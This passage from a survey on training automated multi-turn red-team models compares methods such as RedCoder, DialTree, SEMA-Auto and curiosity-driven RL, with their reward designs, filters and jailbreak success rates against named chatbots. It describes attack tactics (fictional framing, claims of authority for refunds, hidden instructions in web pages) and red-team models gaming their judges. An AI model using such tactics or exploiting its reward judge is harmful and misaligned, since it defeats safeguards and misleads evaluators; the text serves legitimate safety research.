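Adding context often makes a statement less harmful. Anuchitanukul and colleagues re-examined a collection of tweets that people had labelled twice, first without the preceding conversation and then with it. The label changed for 1,070 tweets (12%), and 81% of those changes were from toxic to harmless. One of the researchers read the changed cases and judged that the context had been necessary in 55% of them, 31% were mistakes in one of the two rounds of labelling, and 14% were too unclear to call. Many of the tweets that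 became harmless used swear words only for emphasis. A model that invents a friendly conversation around a rude remark may make an insult read as a joke.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues also generated synthetic tweets and contexts, but assigned labels according to how each example was made. For example, they had a model write a toxic context for a harmless tweet and then labelled the tweet toxic. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct labels. One of their examples of a toxic tweet is a rambling sentence about making money, in response to a remark about someone being famous. They still report that toxicity classifiers can benefit from synthetic data. A classifier may work well despite some bad examples in a large training set, but a red-team model trained on the same examples would learn to write similar text.

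Drift can also occur when the model rewrites a harmful request, as it did in three of the 50 CoSafe dialogues that Yu and colleagues checked. That is 6%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 16%. Between about 30 and 230 of all 1,400 dialogues could therefore be affected.

The target's output can also drift from the original question. Sharma and colleagues screened out attacks that elicited harmful text on a different subject. Training on such attacks would teach a classifier to treat off-topic text as an answer to a dangerous question.

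Their evaluation of jailbreaks uses a comparison that could catch such an answer. A model lists the topics and phrases that a real answer should contain, and a grader counts how many appear in the output. For a rude note to the neighbour, the list might include the uncut grass, the accusation of laziness and an insult. A rude poem about politicians would match at most the insult. The grader can also recognise the listed points in another language, which a simple word comparison would miss. But the list reflects one model's idea of a good answer, so a harmful reply that takes a different approach could score badly.

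Wallace and colleagues use a second filter to check where the harm came from. They reject attacks that already contain the disallowed content and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the user gains no materially new information. For example, if a user pasted in a complete rude note and asked for it in French, the reply would be about as rude as the original. A judge that looks only at the output would count this as a success, even though the chatbot only translated the note.

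This reasoning works well for dangerous instructions, where the harm comes from what the user learns. It is less convincing for abuse, since a translation might let someone harass a neighbour who speaks only French. Developers who build conversations around existing harmful comments also need to apply the rule narrowly, because testing whether a chatbot agrees with an insult requires putting the insult in the user's message. A filter that rejected every conversation containing an insult would make this test impossible.

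### How label errors affect the threshold

Zhang and colleagues relied on automatic classifiers throughout their reverse-generation experiments, then manually checked 100 pairs of messages and replies from BAD+, their finished dataset. The classifiers had assigned the right category to 91% of the messages (95% confidence interval about 84% to 95%) and the right safety label to 86% of the replies (about 78% to 91%). This check measured only the accuracy of the labels, not whether the messages were coherent or realistic.

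The safety errors matter because BAD+ kept a message only if at least half of its ten sampled replies from each chatbot counted as unsafe. Suppose the classifiers mislabel 14% of safe replies and 14% of unsafe ones. If the true share of unsafe replies is $q$, the expected measured share is

$$0.86q + 0.14(1-q) = 0.14 + 0.72q.$$

A true rate of 50% is still measured as 50% on average, but lower rates are overestimated. For example, a true rate of 20% is measured as about 28%, which raises a message's chance of passing one chatbot's test from 3% to 12%. If the results for the three chatbots were independent, the message would pass all three only about once in 500 attempts.

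The result is much worse if all 14 errors were safe replies labelled unsafe. In BAD+, about 80% of replies had an unsafe label. If the checked sample was similar, 80 of its 100 replies were labelled unsafe, but only 66 were really unsafe. The classifiers would then have mislabelled 14 of the 34 safe replies, or 41%. At that error rate, a message with a true rate of only 15% would reach the 50% threshold on average. If all 14 errors were instead unsafe replies labelled safe, a message would need a true rate of about 59%.

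The truth probably lies between these extremes. Counting a reply as unsafe if either classifier flags it makes false alarms more likely. However, false alarms may be less common among messages in general than in the sample, because wrongly flagged replies help a message pass the filter and the sample contained only messages that had passed. The overall accuracy figure can't settle this. A developer would need to know how many safe replies and how many unsafe replies the classifiers got wrong, preferably from a sample taken before filtering. More replies per message would reduce random variation but wouldn't fix a classifier that always misreads the same kind of reply.

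### What strict filters throw away

Real conversations would fail some of these checks. Many turns in BAD have little to do with what came before, even though people wrote the user's side of every conversation. Someone typing in a second language may combine words in unusual ways, and someone who is upset may change the subject abruptly. Developers should want to know if a chatbot handles these users badly, but a strict filter would remove the conversations that could reveal the problem.

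Using several filters makes this worse. Suppose 900 ordinary and 100 unusual conversations, all usable, go through four filters that each pass 90% of the ordinary ones but only 60% of the unusual ones. If the filters make mistakes independently, about 590 ordinary and 13 unusual conversations remain. The unusual share falls from 10% to about 2%, although no single filter looks especially harsh.

To estimate how many usable conversations are rejected by mistake, a developer can have people read a random sample of the rejected ones. If 20 out of 200 are usable, about 10% of the rejections are mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. The readers should also record which check rejected each usable conversation, so that the developer can loosen only that check while the others still reject garbled text.

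## How does a red-team model learn what to say next?

The simplest conversational red-team model needs no training, only a prompt like those Perez and colleagues used for their longer conversations. *Exploring Straightforward Conversational Red-Teaming* (Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 2.

The experiment used 100 varied questions from AttaQ, a collection of adversarial questions, each as the goal of an attack. GPT-3.5 scored every reply from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), and the table gives the average of each attack's highest score. When a tactic required a model to write messages, each model attacked a copy of itself.

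| Tactic | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question once | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.21 |
| Ask, then keep requesting a different answer | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| Five separate single-message attempts | 1.60 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 2.54 |
| Five-turn conversation that opens with the question | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 2.23 |
| Five-turn conversation with a free opening | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.59 | 2.64 |
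| Free opening, best of five drafts at each turn | 1.46 | 1.54 | 2.17 | 3.12 |

Letting the attacker choose its own opening worked better than starting with the harmful question, except against the smaller Llama. In the five separate attempts, the attacker could read the replies to its earlier tries, but the target started afresh each time. This worked better than ordinary five-turn conversations against the smaller Llama and GPT-3.5, so some of the apparent benefit of conversation may just come from being able to try again.

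Picking the best of five drafts at each turn gave the highest score for three of the four models. It also used 25 replies per conversation instead of five. The same judge picked the drafts and produced the final scores, so part of the gain may come from replies it overrated.

Kour and colleagues also tried every pairing of attacker and target. Mixtral, which had less safety training than the others, was the strongest attacker against all four targets and the easiest to attack. Developers may therefore have trouble using the most capable model available as the attacker, because such models usually have extensive safety training. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. If refusals were independent, GPT-4 would complete a five-turn attack without refusing in only about one in 13,000 conversations. When the attacker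 refuses, the target receives no attack, so counting that turn as a failed attack would overstate the target's resistance.

### Learning from finished conversations

Fine-tuning can remove most of these refusals and teach the model how a conversational attack develops. The earlier example, in which a user asks about mowing, complains about the man next door and then requests a rude note, gives three training examples:

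| What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|
| The goal, which is to get a rude note about a neighbour | The question about mowing |
| The goal, the question and the chatbot's answer | The complaint about the man next door |
| The goal, both earlier messages and both replies | The request for the note |

With $g$ for the goal and the notation used earlier for messages and replies, training minimises

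$$-\sum_{i} \log p_r(x_i \mid g, x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}).$$

The red-team model learns to take the chatbot's replies into account, but not to write them. If the researchers left the replies out of the training data, the model would learn to follow a script regardless of what the chatbot said.

The red-team model in *RedCoder* learns from pairs like these, taken from conversations between two models. One model tries to obtain insecure code from the other, which plays a coding assistant. A separate guardrail model checks the conversation after each reply. If it finds the conversation unsafe, a refusal replaces the reply and the attack continues. The training data can therefore include refusals and the messages that eventually got past them. A red-team model needs these examples because real targets refuse often.

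When a conversation ends, Amazon CodeGuru, a commercial security scanner, checks the code for vulnerabilities. The attacker reads the result and the previous conversation before trying again, and the researchers keep only the successful attempts for training. Another model compares each failed attempt with the success that followed and summarises what changed. During later attacks, the trained model looks up the summary from the past exchange most similar to the latest one.

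In tests on 170 coding tasks, RedCoder obtained vulnerable code in 39% to 65% of conversations, depending on the target. The four competing attacks reached at most 33%, but they were weak comparisons. On two of the four targets, all four did worse than simply asking for the code, which succeeded 9% to 24% of the time across the targets. A quarter of the test tasks (43 of 170) had also appeared in the practice conversations, although with a different coding assistant.

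Another weakness of training on successful conversations is that the model learns to copy every message in them, including any that didn't help. If the question about mowing did nothing to obtain the rude note, the model will learn to ask it anyway.

### Single-message training in long conversations

Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10,724 examples to make a red-team model. Training took about ten hours on one A100 graphics processor because it updated only a small set of added weights and kept the original model fixed in compressed form. The examples came from three public lists of harmful requests and variants that GPT-4o-mini wrote.

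*ADVERSA* describes the examples as single-turn, although its list of data sources also includes a program for generating conversations. The main experiment used the model for up to ten rounds. In preliminary runs of 30 turns, the model began to lose its goal and copy the target's friendly tone after about turn 15. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights instead of attacking. Owiredu-Ashley calls this "attacker drift".

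The proposed explanation is that the red-team model was trained only on adversarial examples, but a long conversation fills up with the target's polite, helpful text, and the model continues in the style of what it has just read. This is plausible, but testing it would require training a second model the same way on full conversations, which Owiredu-Ashley didn't do.

Owiredu-Ashley responded by cutting the limit to ten rounds and instructing the model not to mirror or compliment the target. The model still refused to write three messages in the main experiment. With the shorter limit, the experiment also can't show whether a target would resist for 30 rounds against an attacker that kept to its goal.

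### Learning to think before writing

MTSA's red-team model writes down thoughts before each message. To test whether these thoughts help, Guo and colleagues removed them from the training data and trained the model again. The retrained model obtained clearly less toxic replies. This is better evidence that the thoughts help than MTSA's lead over other attacks, because the thoughts were the only thing the researchers deliberately changed.

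Guo and colleagues also found that a small set of varied examples was enough. They started with 400 synthetic examples and used either the 50, 100 or 200 that were least alike, or all 400. After one round of further training, the model that had started with 100 had the best balance of toxicity and variety. Replacing Zephyr-7B with the newer Qwen2.5-7B made the attacks more varied but hardly more harmful. They suggest that attacking a chatbot depends more on following instructions and some creativity than on general ability.

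In later rounds of training, which go beyond imitation, the red-team model writes alternative messages at a chosen point in a conversation and continues the conversation from each one to the end. Preference training then makes the model more likely to write the message that led to the better ending. This can reward a harmless question about mowing if it leads to a rude note three turns later. The reward also favours variety.

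The finished model still performed poorly in long conversations. Its average toxicity score peaked at 3.49 in the third turn, then fell to 2.84 in the fifth and 2.15 in the eighth. Training conversations lasted at most five turns, and Guo and colleagues say the model can't plan effectively over many more turns.

### One reward for a whole conversation

Reinforcement learning lets the red-team model try approaches that its training examples don't contain. When the conversation is modeled as a Markov decision process, the state at each turn is the goal plus everything written so far, and the model's action is its next message. The next state adds that message and the target's reply. The simplest design gives one reward per conversation, 1 if it produced the harmful output and 0 if it didn't.

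Several recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of conversations with the same goal. If conversation $i$ has the reward $R_i$, its score relative to the group, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If one conversation in a group of four succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes everything the red-team model wrote in the successful conversation more probable and everything it wrote in the other three less probable. A pointless remark in the successful conversation is reinforced as much as the decisive request. If all four conversations fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group about how to succeed.

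### Branching conversations

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* presents DialTree, which builds the group of conversations by branching from shared opening turns. At every turn, the red-team model writes four messages, each with a thought. The target answers all four, and each answer starts a new branch. A branch stops once it succeeds.

Branching also assigns credit more sensibly. Suppose two of the four conversations in the example share one opening and the other two share another. The successful conversation and one failure open with the same question about mowing. That question receives 1.73 from the success and −0.58 from the failure, a total of 1.15. The other opening leads to two failures and receives −1.15. The mowing question therefore gets positive credit because conversations that began with it did better, while the next message in its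 failed branch still gets negative credit. This example leaves out the algorithm's corrections for conversation length and for overly large updates.

Four branches at every turn would produce 1,024 conversations after five turns. DialTree therefore discards messages in the wrong format and conversations that a classifier labels off-topic. If too many branches remain, it keeps a random selection. Each training group contains 32 conversations.

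The red-team model starts as Llama-3.1 8B and is fine-tuned on 397 conversations that include thoughts. It is then trained with reinforcement learning on 500 goals against a much smaller target model, Llama-3.2 1B, with a KL penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. The reward is 1 if a safety classifier scores any of the target's replies above 0.5 for harm.

Early in training, around 60% of the conversations scored below their group's average. Training made everything in those conversations less likely, including the markers that separate thoughts from messages. Soon almost every conversation was malformed, and the reward collapsed within 40 training steps. The researchers fixed this by leaving the markers out of the calculation for below-average conversations. The share of malformed conversations then stayed under half for most of the training.

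DialTree was tested without branching on 200 goals from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the replies for harm, and only the highest score counted as success. Although DialTree had practised only on a target with a billion parameters, it succeeded 81.5% of the time on average across 12 targets, compared with about 37% for X-Teaming, the best competing method. It reached 71% on Claude 4 Sonnet, where no other method passed 26%.

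In tests of DialTree with a smaller training set and three targets, the format and topic checks on the training material mattered more than branching. Dropping the checks but keeping the branches lowered the success rate by 25 points, while training without branching lowered it by 9.8 points on average.

Longer conversations helped only up to five turns, and success fell slightly at seven. The researchers suspect that a single reward at the end gives too little guidance over that many turns. A similar drop occurred in MTSA, but there the conversations ran longer than those used in training, whereas here the researchers varied the training length itself.

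### Giving each turn its own credit

One alternative is to calculate a separate advantage for every turn. Park, Park and Lee (2026), in *MJ*, combine credit for the immediate result with credit for what happens afterwards, and compare each turn's score with others in the group. They tried both fixed and changing weights, and because both worked well, they attribute the improvement to scoring turns separately rather than to a particular weighting.

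*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) estimates how much credit an earlier round deserves by removing it from a finished conversation, leaving a short note in its place and keeping the final request the same. The round deserves credit if the attack depends on it. Adding this measure for successful conversations raised the average success rate from 72.37% to 77.45%.

Removing rounds one at a time can miss the effect of rounds that do the same job. If the user complains about the neighbour's lawn in one message and his hedge in the next, either complaint alone might be enough to get the rude note. Removing just one would then change nothing, so both would seem useless. *Not All Turns Matter* acknowledges that rounds interact strongly and treats its scores as approximations.

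### A guide for each message

In *There are Levels to It*, Belaire and colleagues divide the work between two trained parts. At each turn, a high-level part takes the goal and the conversation and writes a guide, such as a persona or a style of questioning. A low-level part then uses the conversation and the guide to write the message. It is not given the goal, so the high-level part has to steer the conversation through its guides.

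The high-level part learns with the help of a critic, which estimates how useful a guide will be over the rest of the conversation. Let $u$ be the judge's probability that a text is unsafe in its context, $x_t$ the message, $y_t$ the reply and $s_{t+1}$ the conversation after that reply. The value of a guide is the average of

$$u(y_t) - u(x_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

$V$ is the expected value of the remaining conversation, and $\gamma$ is a number that makes later rewards count somewhat less. The first two terms reward harmful replies to harmless-looking messages.

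The question about mowing and its answer are both harmless, so the first two terms are about zero. If the conversation's expected future value is now 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the guide behind the question is still worth 0.54. A guide that leads straight to an insult might produce a message with an unsafe probability of 0.5, followed by a refusal with an unsafe probability near zero. If the future value after the refusal is 0.1, that guide is worth about −0.41.

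The low-level part learns from rewards for individual tokens. For a message $x$, Belaire and colleagues calculate

$$G(x) = u(y) - u(x) + \text{similarity}(\text{guide}, x).$$

They then hide a token and calculate $G$ again, and the drop in $G$ is that token's reward. They also hide pairs of tokens, because a message that calls someone lazy and useless may still look rude after either word is hidden. A 50-token message contains 1,225 pairs, so they search only the tokens that are most important according to the judge's attention weights.

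The reply $y$ stays the same throughout this calculation, because the target never answers the message with the word hidden. A token's reward therefore reflects how it changes the judge's scores and the match with the guide, which may differ from how it influenced the target. Still, Belaire and colleagues found that this method worked better than spreading the reward evenly over the message or giving more of it to later tokens.

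The system was trained from Llama-3 8B and compared with seven other methods, with five messages allowed per attack. Against Llama-3.1 8B, with the full conversation in view, it succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 41% for X-Teaming. Against GPT-5.4-mini, it succeeded 41% of the time, about twice the best competing rate.

Some competing methods did far better when the target received only the latest message. WildTeaming, which combines tactics from real users' attacks, had a 65% success rate on Llama in that setting but only 10.3% when the target also received the earlier attempts. A red-team evaluation that withholds the earlier conversation from the target can therefore greatly overstate how well an attack would work.

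Training the high-level and low-level parts together gave a success rate of 75.2% on Llama. Training only the low-level part gave 47%, training only the high-level part gave 40.7%, and training neither gave 2.1%. Training both clearly helped, but 75.2% is also the system's score when the target receives only the latest message. If all these comparisons used that setting, they don't show how much each part contributes when the target also receives the earlier messages.

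### Learning when to stop

A red-team model also has to recognise when it has succeeded. If the chatbot has already written the rude note, another message may make it apologise and take the note back. Many systems use a judge during the attack to decide whether to stop, which takes extra computation and lets the judge's mistakes affect the result. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the red-team model itself to decide, after each reply, whether to send another message or stop.

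With ordinary reinforcement learning, after one or two updates the model either always continued to the turn limit or always stopped after one message. Feng and colleagues call this "decision collapse". They tried penalising long conversations and rewarding correct decisions, but nearly every variant still collapsed or came close.

Reinforcement learning can only reward decisions that the model makes. If the probability of stopping falls to 1 in 1,000, a batch of 40 decisions has about a 4% chance of including a stop. A bonus for stopping correctly will almost never apply, so the model can't easily learn to stop again.

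SEMA-Auto avoids this in two stages. In the first, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B writes complete attack plans, and the researchers run them against Llama-3.1 8B. Qwen writes each plan all at once because it tended to lose track of the goal when writing turn by turn. A GPT-4.1-based scorer rates Llama's replies. The researchers cut each conversation at its first success, add the correct decision before every message, and fine-tune Qwen on the results. Failed conversations count 0.3 times as much as successful ones because they contain only decisions to continue.

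The second stage uses reinforcement learning for the messages and ordinary supervised learning for the decisions. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha L_{\text{decision}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the final reply scores higher and $L_{\text{decision}}$ is the average negative log probability of the correct decision. The correct decision is to stop if the last reply scored at least 0.9 and to continue otherwise. This raises the probability of stopping at the right time even if the model never chose to stop in that batch. With $\alpha = 0$, the model's decisions were right 60% of the time on a balanced test, where guessing would give 50%. With the highest weight that Feng and colleagues tried, they were right 92% of the time.

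In the main tests, which covered five targets, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 82.6% of the AdvBench requests, using an average of 2.7 messages. Its predecessor, SEMA, always sent seven messages and succeeded on 74.5%. SEMA did slightly better on the Llama model that both had trained against (79% vs. 77.5%), but SEMA-Auto did much better on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither had trained against (76% vs. 54.8%).

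Much of SEMA-Auto's advantage over SEMA seems to come from stopping once the target has given a harmful reply. SEMA-Auto led by about 15 points on HarmBench when only the last reply counted, but by 5 points when a harmful reply at any point counted. SEMA had evidently obtained many harmful replies and then continued the conversation until the target gave a safe one.

The threshold for stopping also affected what kind of attack the model learned. With a threshold of 0.7, the model used an average of 1.02 messages, so it had hardly learned to hold a conversation. With a threshold of 0.95, it used an average of 2.47. A developer who wants to find failures that develop over several turns therefore needs a scoring system that doesn't count a mildly harmful first reply as a success.

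### Data, computing and access to the target

| Method | Training material | Target during training | Notable computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Kour and colleagues) | None | None | Running the attacker, target and judge |
| *RedCoder* | Successful simulated conversations | A coding assistant with a guardrail | Repeated practice conversations and code scans |
| ADVERSA (Owiredu-Ashley) | 10,724 examples | None | About ten hours on one A100 |
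| MTSA (Guo and colleagues) | Selected synthetic conversations, 2,073 goals | Zephyr-7B and Llama 2 7B | Replaying conversations to the end, on eight A800s |
| DialTree | 397 conversations, 500 goals | Llama-3.2 1B | Groups of 32 conversations |
| Two-level method (Belaire and colleagues) | HarmBench goals | An 8B open model | Rescoring messages with tokens hidden |
| SEMA-Auto (Feng and colleagues) | 416 goals | Llama-3.1 8B, or the final target | GPT-4.1 scores for the replies |

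SEMA-Auto needs no ready-made conversations because its starting model writes them, but it requires many calls to GPT-4.1. ADVERSA's model takes fewer resources to train, but its training includes no practice in responding to a target.

The success rates don't reliably rank these methods. Three of the papers tested X-Teaming for comparison, each on GPT-4o with HarmBench goals. Its success rate was 48% in the DialTree paper, 52.8% in SEMA-Auto and 17.5% in *There are Levels to It*. The papers selected different goals and used different judges and conversation rules, and those choices evidently affected the success rate more than many of the claimed improvements did.

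All the methods in the table need only the target's written replies, not its weights or internal calculations, but reinforcement learning needs a great many replies. Without branching, 32 five-turn conversations for each of 500 goals would require up to 80,000 replies for one pass through the goals. A company can do this with its own model, but an outside tester would have to pay for every reply and might lose access for sending so many harmful requests. Training against a small open model avoids both problems if the attacks also work on the real target.

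DialTree's results on Claude 4 Sonnet suggest that this can work well, but Feng and colleagues had less success with newer models. They report that GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra strongly resisted every red-team model that hadn't trained against them. After training directly against each one, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 59.6% of the HarmBench requests on average, and on 38.4% with GPT-6 Astra. But direct training didn't always help. The method from *Not All Turns Matter* reached only 3.8% on GPT-6 Astra after the same kind of training.

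## What stops a red-team model from repeating one trick or exploiting its judge?

A red-team model that earns reward only for success has no reason to keep its second-best trick. Suppose a shop's bot grants an improper refund 90% of the time when a customer claims to know the owner, and 80% of the time when a customer claims that another employee has already approved it. If the model mentions the owner with probability $q$ and the employee otherwise, its average reward is

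$$0.9q + 0.8(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Training therefore removes the claim about the employee, although the shop would want to know about both weaknesses. Even if the two claims worked equally well, one of them would probably succeed more often early on by luck. The model would then write it more often, collect more rewards for it and become still more likely to write it.

The KL penalty limits this mode collapse. The model that maximises the penalised reward gives each message $x$ a probability proportional to

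$$p_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta},$$

where $r(x)$ is the message's average reward. Suppose the starting model writes both claims equally often. With $\beta = 0.02$, the claim about the owner ends up about 148 times as common as the other. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is only 1.2 times as common, but the penalty now also protects useless messages. If the starting model wrote 100 useless messages for each one about the owner, the trained model would still write about 17.

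In this simple example, $\beta = 0.1$ would keep both claims and remove nearly all the useless messages. A good weight is harder to find for real attacks. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried several weights for the penalty, and each one that made the attacks more varied also made them less successful.

### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues added rewards for writing something new. In the notation used earlier, their red-team model maximises

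$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - \lambda_E \log p_r(x) + \lambda_1 B_1(x) + \lambda_2 B_2(x)\,\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_r \,\|\, p_0).$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which gives a higher reward to messages the model was unlikely to write. $B_1$ is the negative of Self-BLEU, so it falls when a message shares phrases with earlier ones. $B_2$ falls when a message is close in meaning to earlier ones. It measures this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Both $B_1$ and $B_2$ compare the message with everything the model has written during training.

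Unlike an entropy bonus, a novelty reward depends on the record of past attacks. A model that picks evenly among 20 attacks gets the same entropy bonus in every round, but its novelty reward shrinks as those attacks accumulate in the record. It then has to produce a new attack to earn a higher novelty reward.

The red-team model was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. When the task was to make another GPT-2 continue film reviews in a toxic way, the novelty rewards produced much more varied attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning, with about the same success. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the attacks were both more varied and more successful. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploring more helped because working attacks on these models were harder to find. Drawing words more randomly increased variety less than the novelty rewards did, and the entropy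 bonus alone hardly changed it.

They then attacked a Llama 2 chatbot whose developers had reported no toxic replies on a standard test, and found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier called toxic. The printed examples cast doubt on that count. The classifier gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply telling the user that a medical career was unrealistic because the user was a language model. Another flagged reply denied that college football exists. Few people would call these bad answers toxic. A red-team model rewarded for novelty can find new prompts that make the classifier err as easily as new prompts that draw toxic replies.

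### Separate goals and repeated attempts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a language model to generate thousands of goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting requests from an existing dataset. Each goal came with its own success criterion, such as "gives the customer a refund without a receipt". Another language model checked the target's reply against that criterion, and its probability of answering "yes" became a reward. Because the criterion changes with the goal, a red-team model that always talks about refunds can't satisfy the criteria for unrelated goals.

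The model could still use the same style of attack for every goal, so Beutel and colleagues had it make five attempts at each one during training. After each attempt, it was asked for a different attack. These are separate attempts on the target, and the target never sees the earlier ones. From the second attempt on, the reward included

$$1 - \max_{t<T}\,\text{sim}(x_t, x_T),$$

where $x_T$ is the latest attack and $\text{sim}$ is its similarity to an earlier one. Taking the maximum means that an attack copied from any earlier attempt earns almost nothing.

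One version measured only how similar the attacks were in style. For example, a request for a rude note to a neighbour and one for a rude note to a landlord use the same trick if both ask for the note as a line in a play. To isolate the trick, the researchers subtracted from each attack's embedding the part that pointed in the same directions as the embeddings of all the goals in the batch.

The total reward multiplied the scores for success, difference from earlier attempts and brevity, so the model couldn't make up for a near-zero score on one by doing well on the others. Without the brevity score, the model could have looked original by adding irrelevant text. For the first attempt, a score for resembling an example attack replaced the score for difference.

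Beutel and colleagues tested red-team models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows results on the task of eliciting unsafe replies, averaged over three training runs and ten attempts per goal. Higher variety scores mean more varied attacks.

| Method | Success rate | Variety of attacks | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with an example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
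| Reward for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, trained on five attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the reward for different styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates come from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which checks whether a reply is unsafe but not whether it meets the goal. The model trained on single attempts met the goals' own criteria only 15% of the time, and the models trained on five attempts met them 3% of the time. The models had mostly learned to elicit whatever unsafe text the classifier would flag.

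This was possible because the reward's success score was the average of the classifier's score and the score for the goal, so a model that ignored the goal could still get half the maximum. Multiplying the two scores would have prevented this but also made rewards rarer early in training. In a separate test with instructions hidden in web pages and tool results, the criterion was the only measure of success. The models trained on five attempts met it 42% of the time, or 35% with the style reward, compared with 2% for prompting.

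### Different words, same trick

Researchers still use both ideas, but red-team models trained with newer methods can still repeat themselves. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) trained red-team models with GRPO, which rewards an attack for doing better than other attacks with the same goal. The models settled on a few ways of presenting a request, mostly as help with a thriller or crime novel.

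Two attempted remedies act on the model's word choice. One is an entropy bonus for the first five tokens, where a message usually sets up its approach. The bonus applies only when the model's word choices become too predictable, and it grows when the attacks are failing. The other, OPEFO, rebalances each training update so that it neither raises nor lowers entropy overall.

| Training | Success rate | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) |
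|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus lowered the success rate by ten points and mostly changed superficial details of the attacks. The model replaced the thriller with a screenplay or a training course, but it still placed each request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. With OPEFO, the model continued to use novels as the setting for its requests.

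Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward has to measure variety in strategy rather than wording. They propose, but didn't test, rewarding strategies that differ from the others in the group, much as Beutel and colleagues had rewarded differences in style.

### Earning reward without a real failure

The reward depends on the judge's verdict, so an attack can earn it without exposing a real failure. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia studied this problem in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. Their targets were financial-services systems with guardrails, which are checks that block forbidden requests or replies.

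In each round, the red-team model writes 12 attacks for each of four goals, and the guarded system answers all 48. A scorer gives each answer a compliance score $c$, from 0 for a clear violation to 1 for full compliance, and the attack earns a reward of $1 - c$. The training system discards near-duplicates and failed measurements, compares each remaining attack with the others for the same goal, and updates the red-team model before the next round. A training run lasts 50 rounds.

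The comparison uses the same advantage as GRPO, except that 0.1 is added to the standard deviation. If one attack in 12 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attack gets an advantage of about 2.4 and each of the others about −0.2. If the judge was wrong to give that attack a 1, the round most strongly reinforces an attack that didn't work.

Liu and colleagues describe two ways a red-team model can be rewarded without completing its task. In one task, the model has to hide a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, in a text so that a detector misses it. If the model leaves the number out, the detector correctly finds nothing, and a reward based only on the detector's output counts this as a success. In other tasks, the judge may credit the wrong violation. If the goal is an improper refund and the bot instead reveals a customer's email address, the leak is a real problem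 for the shop, but the attack hasn't obtained a refund.

The bank's training system already had some protection, since it withheld the reward when the exact data was missing from the attack and told the judge to ignore unrelated violations. But exact matching can reject a readable number written with unusual characters, so the researchers used 800 texts from the red-team model to compare several models as replacements for the check.

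An older language-model check accepted 13.5% of the texts that lacked the data and rejected 11% of those that contained it. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced these error rates to 3% and 3.5%. Jev, a commercial model built to make decisions instead of writing text, reduced them to 2.5% and 3%. The difference in error rates between Opus and Jev could easily be due to chance, but Jev took a median of 0.18 seconds per check, compared with 3.6 seconds for Opus.

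Judging the outcome was harder. Opus was the judge during training, and its recorded verdicts were the standard for comparing other models. Training on those verdicts raised the agreement of a small model, Laya, with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%. But a model that matched Opus perfectly would repeat all its mistakes. The researchers found 274 attacks that Opus had counted as successes, apparently for the wrong violation. One researcher read every case and confirmed that the attack had missed its goal. Jev rejected 223 of these, or 81%.

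A judge that rejects nearly everything would also do well on that test, so Jev's verdicts on other attacks matter. In the general comparison, Jev rejected about a third of the attacks that Opus had counted as successes, and many of those may have been real successes. Jev was evidently more likely to reject a known false success than a typical attack that Opus had credited, but nobody checked whether Opus was right about the typical ones. Jev's 80% agreement with Opus can't be compared with Laya's 92% because the published error rates imply that Opus had marked about 58% of Jev's test cases as successes and only about 21% of Laya's.

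All these tests used recorded attacks. Liu and colleagues didn't retrain the red-team model with a better judge, so the effect on its attacks is unknown. The 274 cases also don't show how common false successes are, because the researchers had searched for them.

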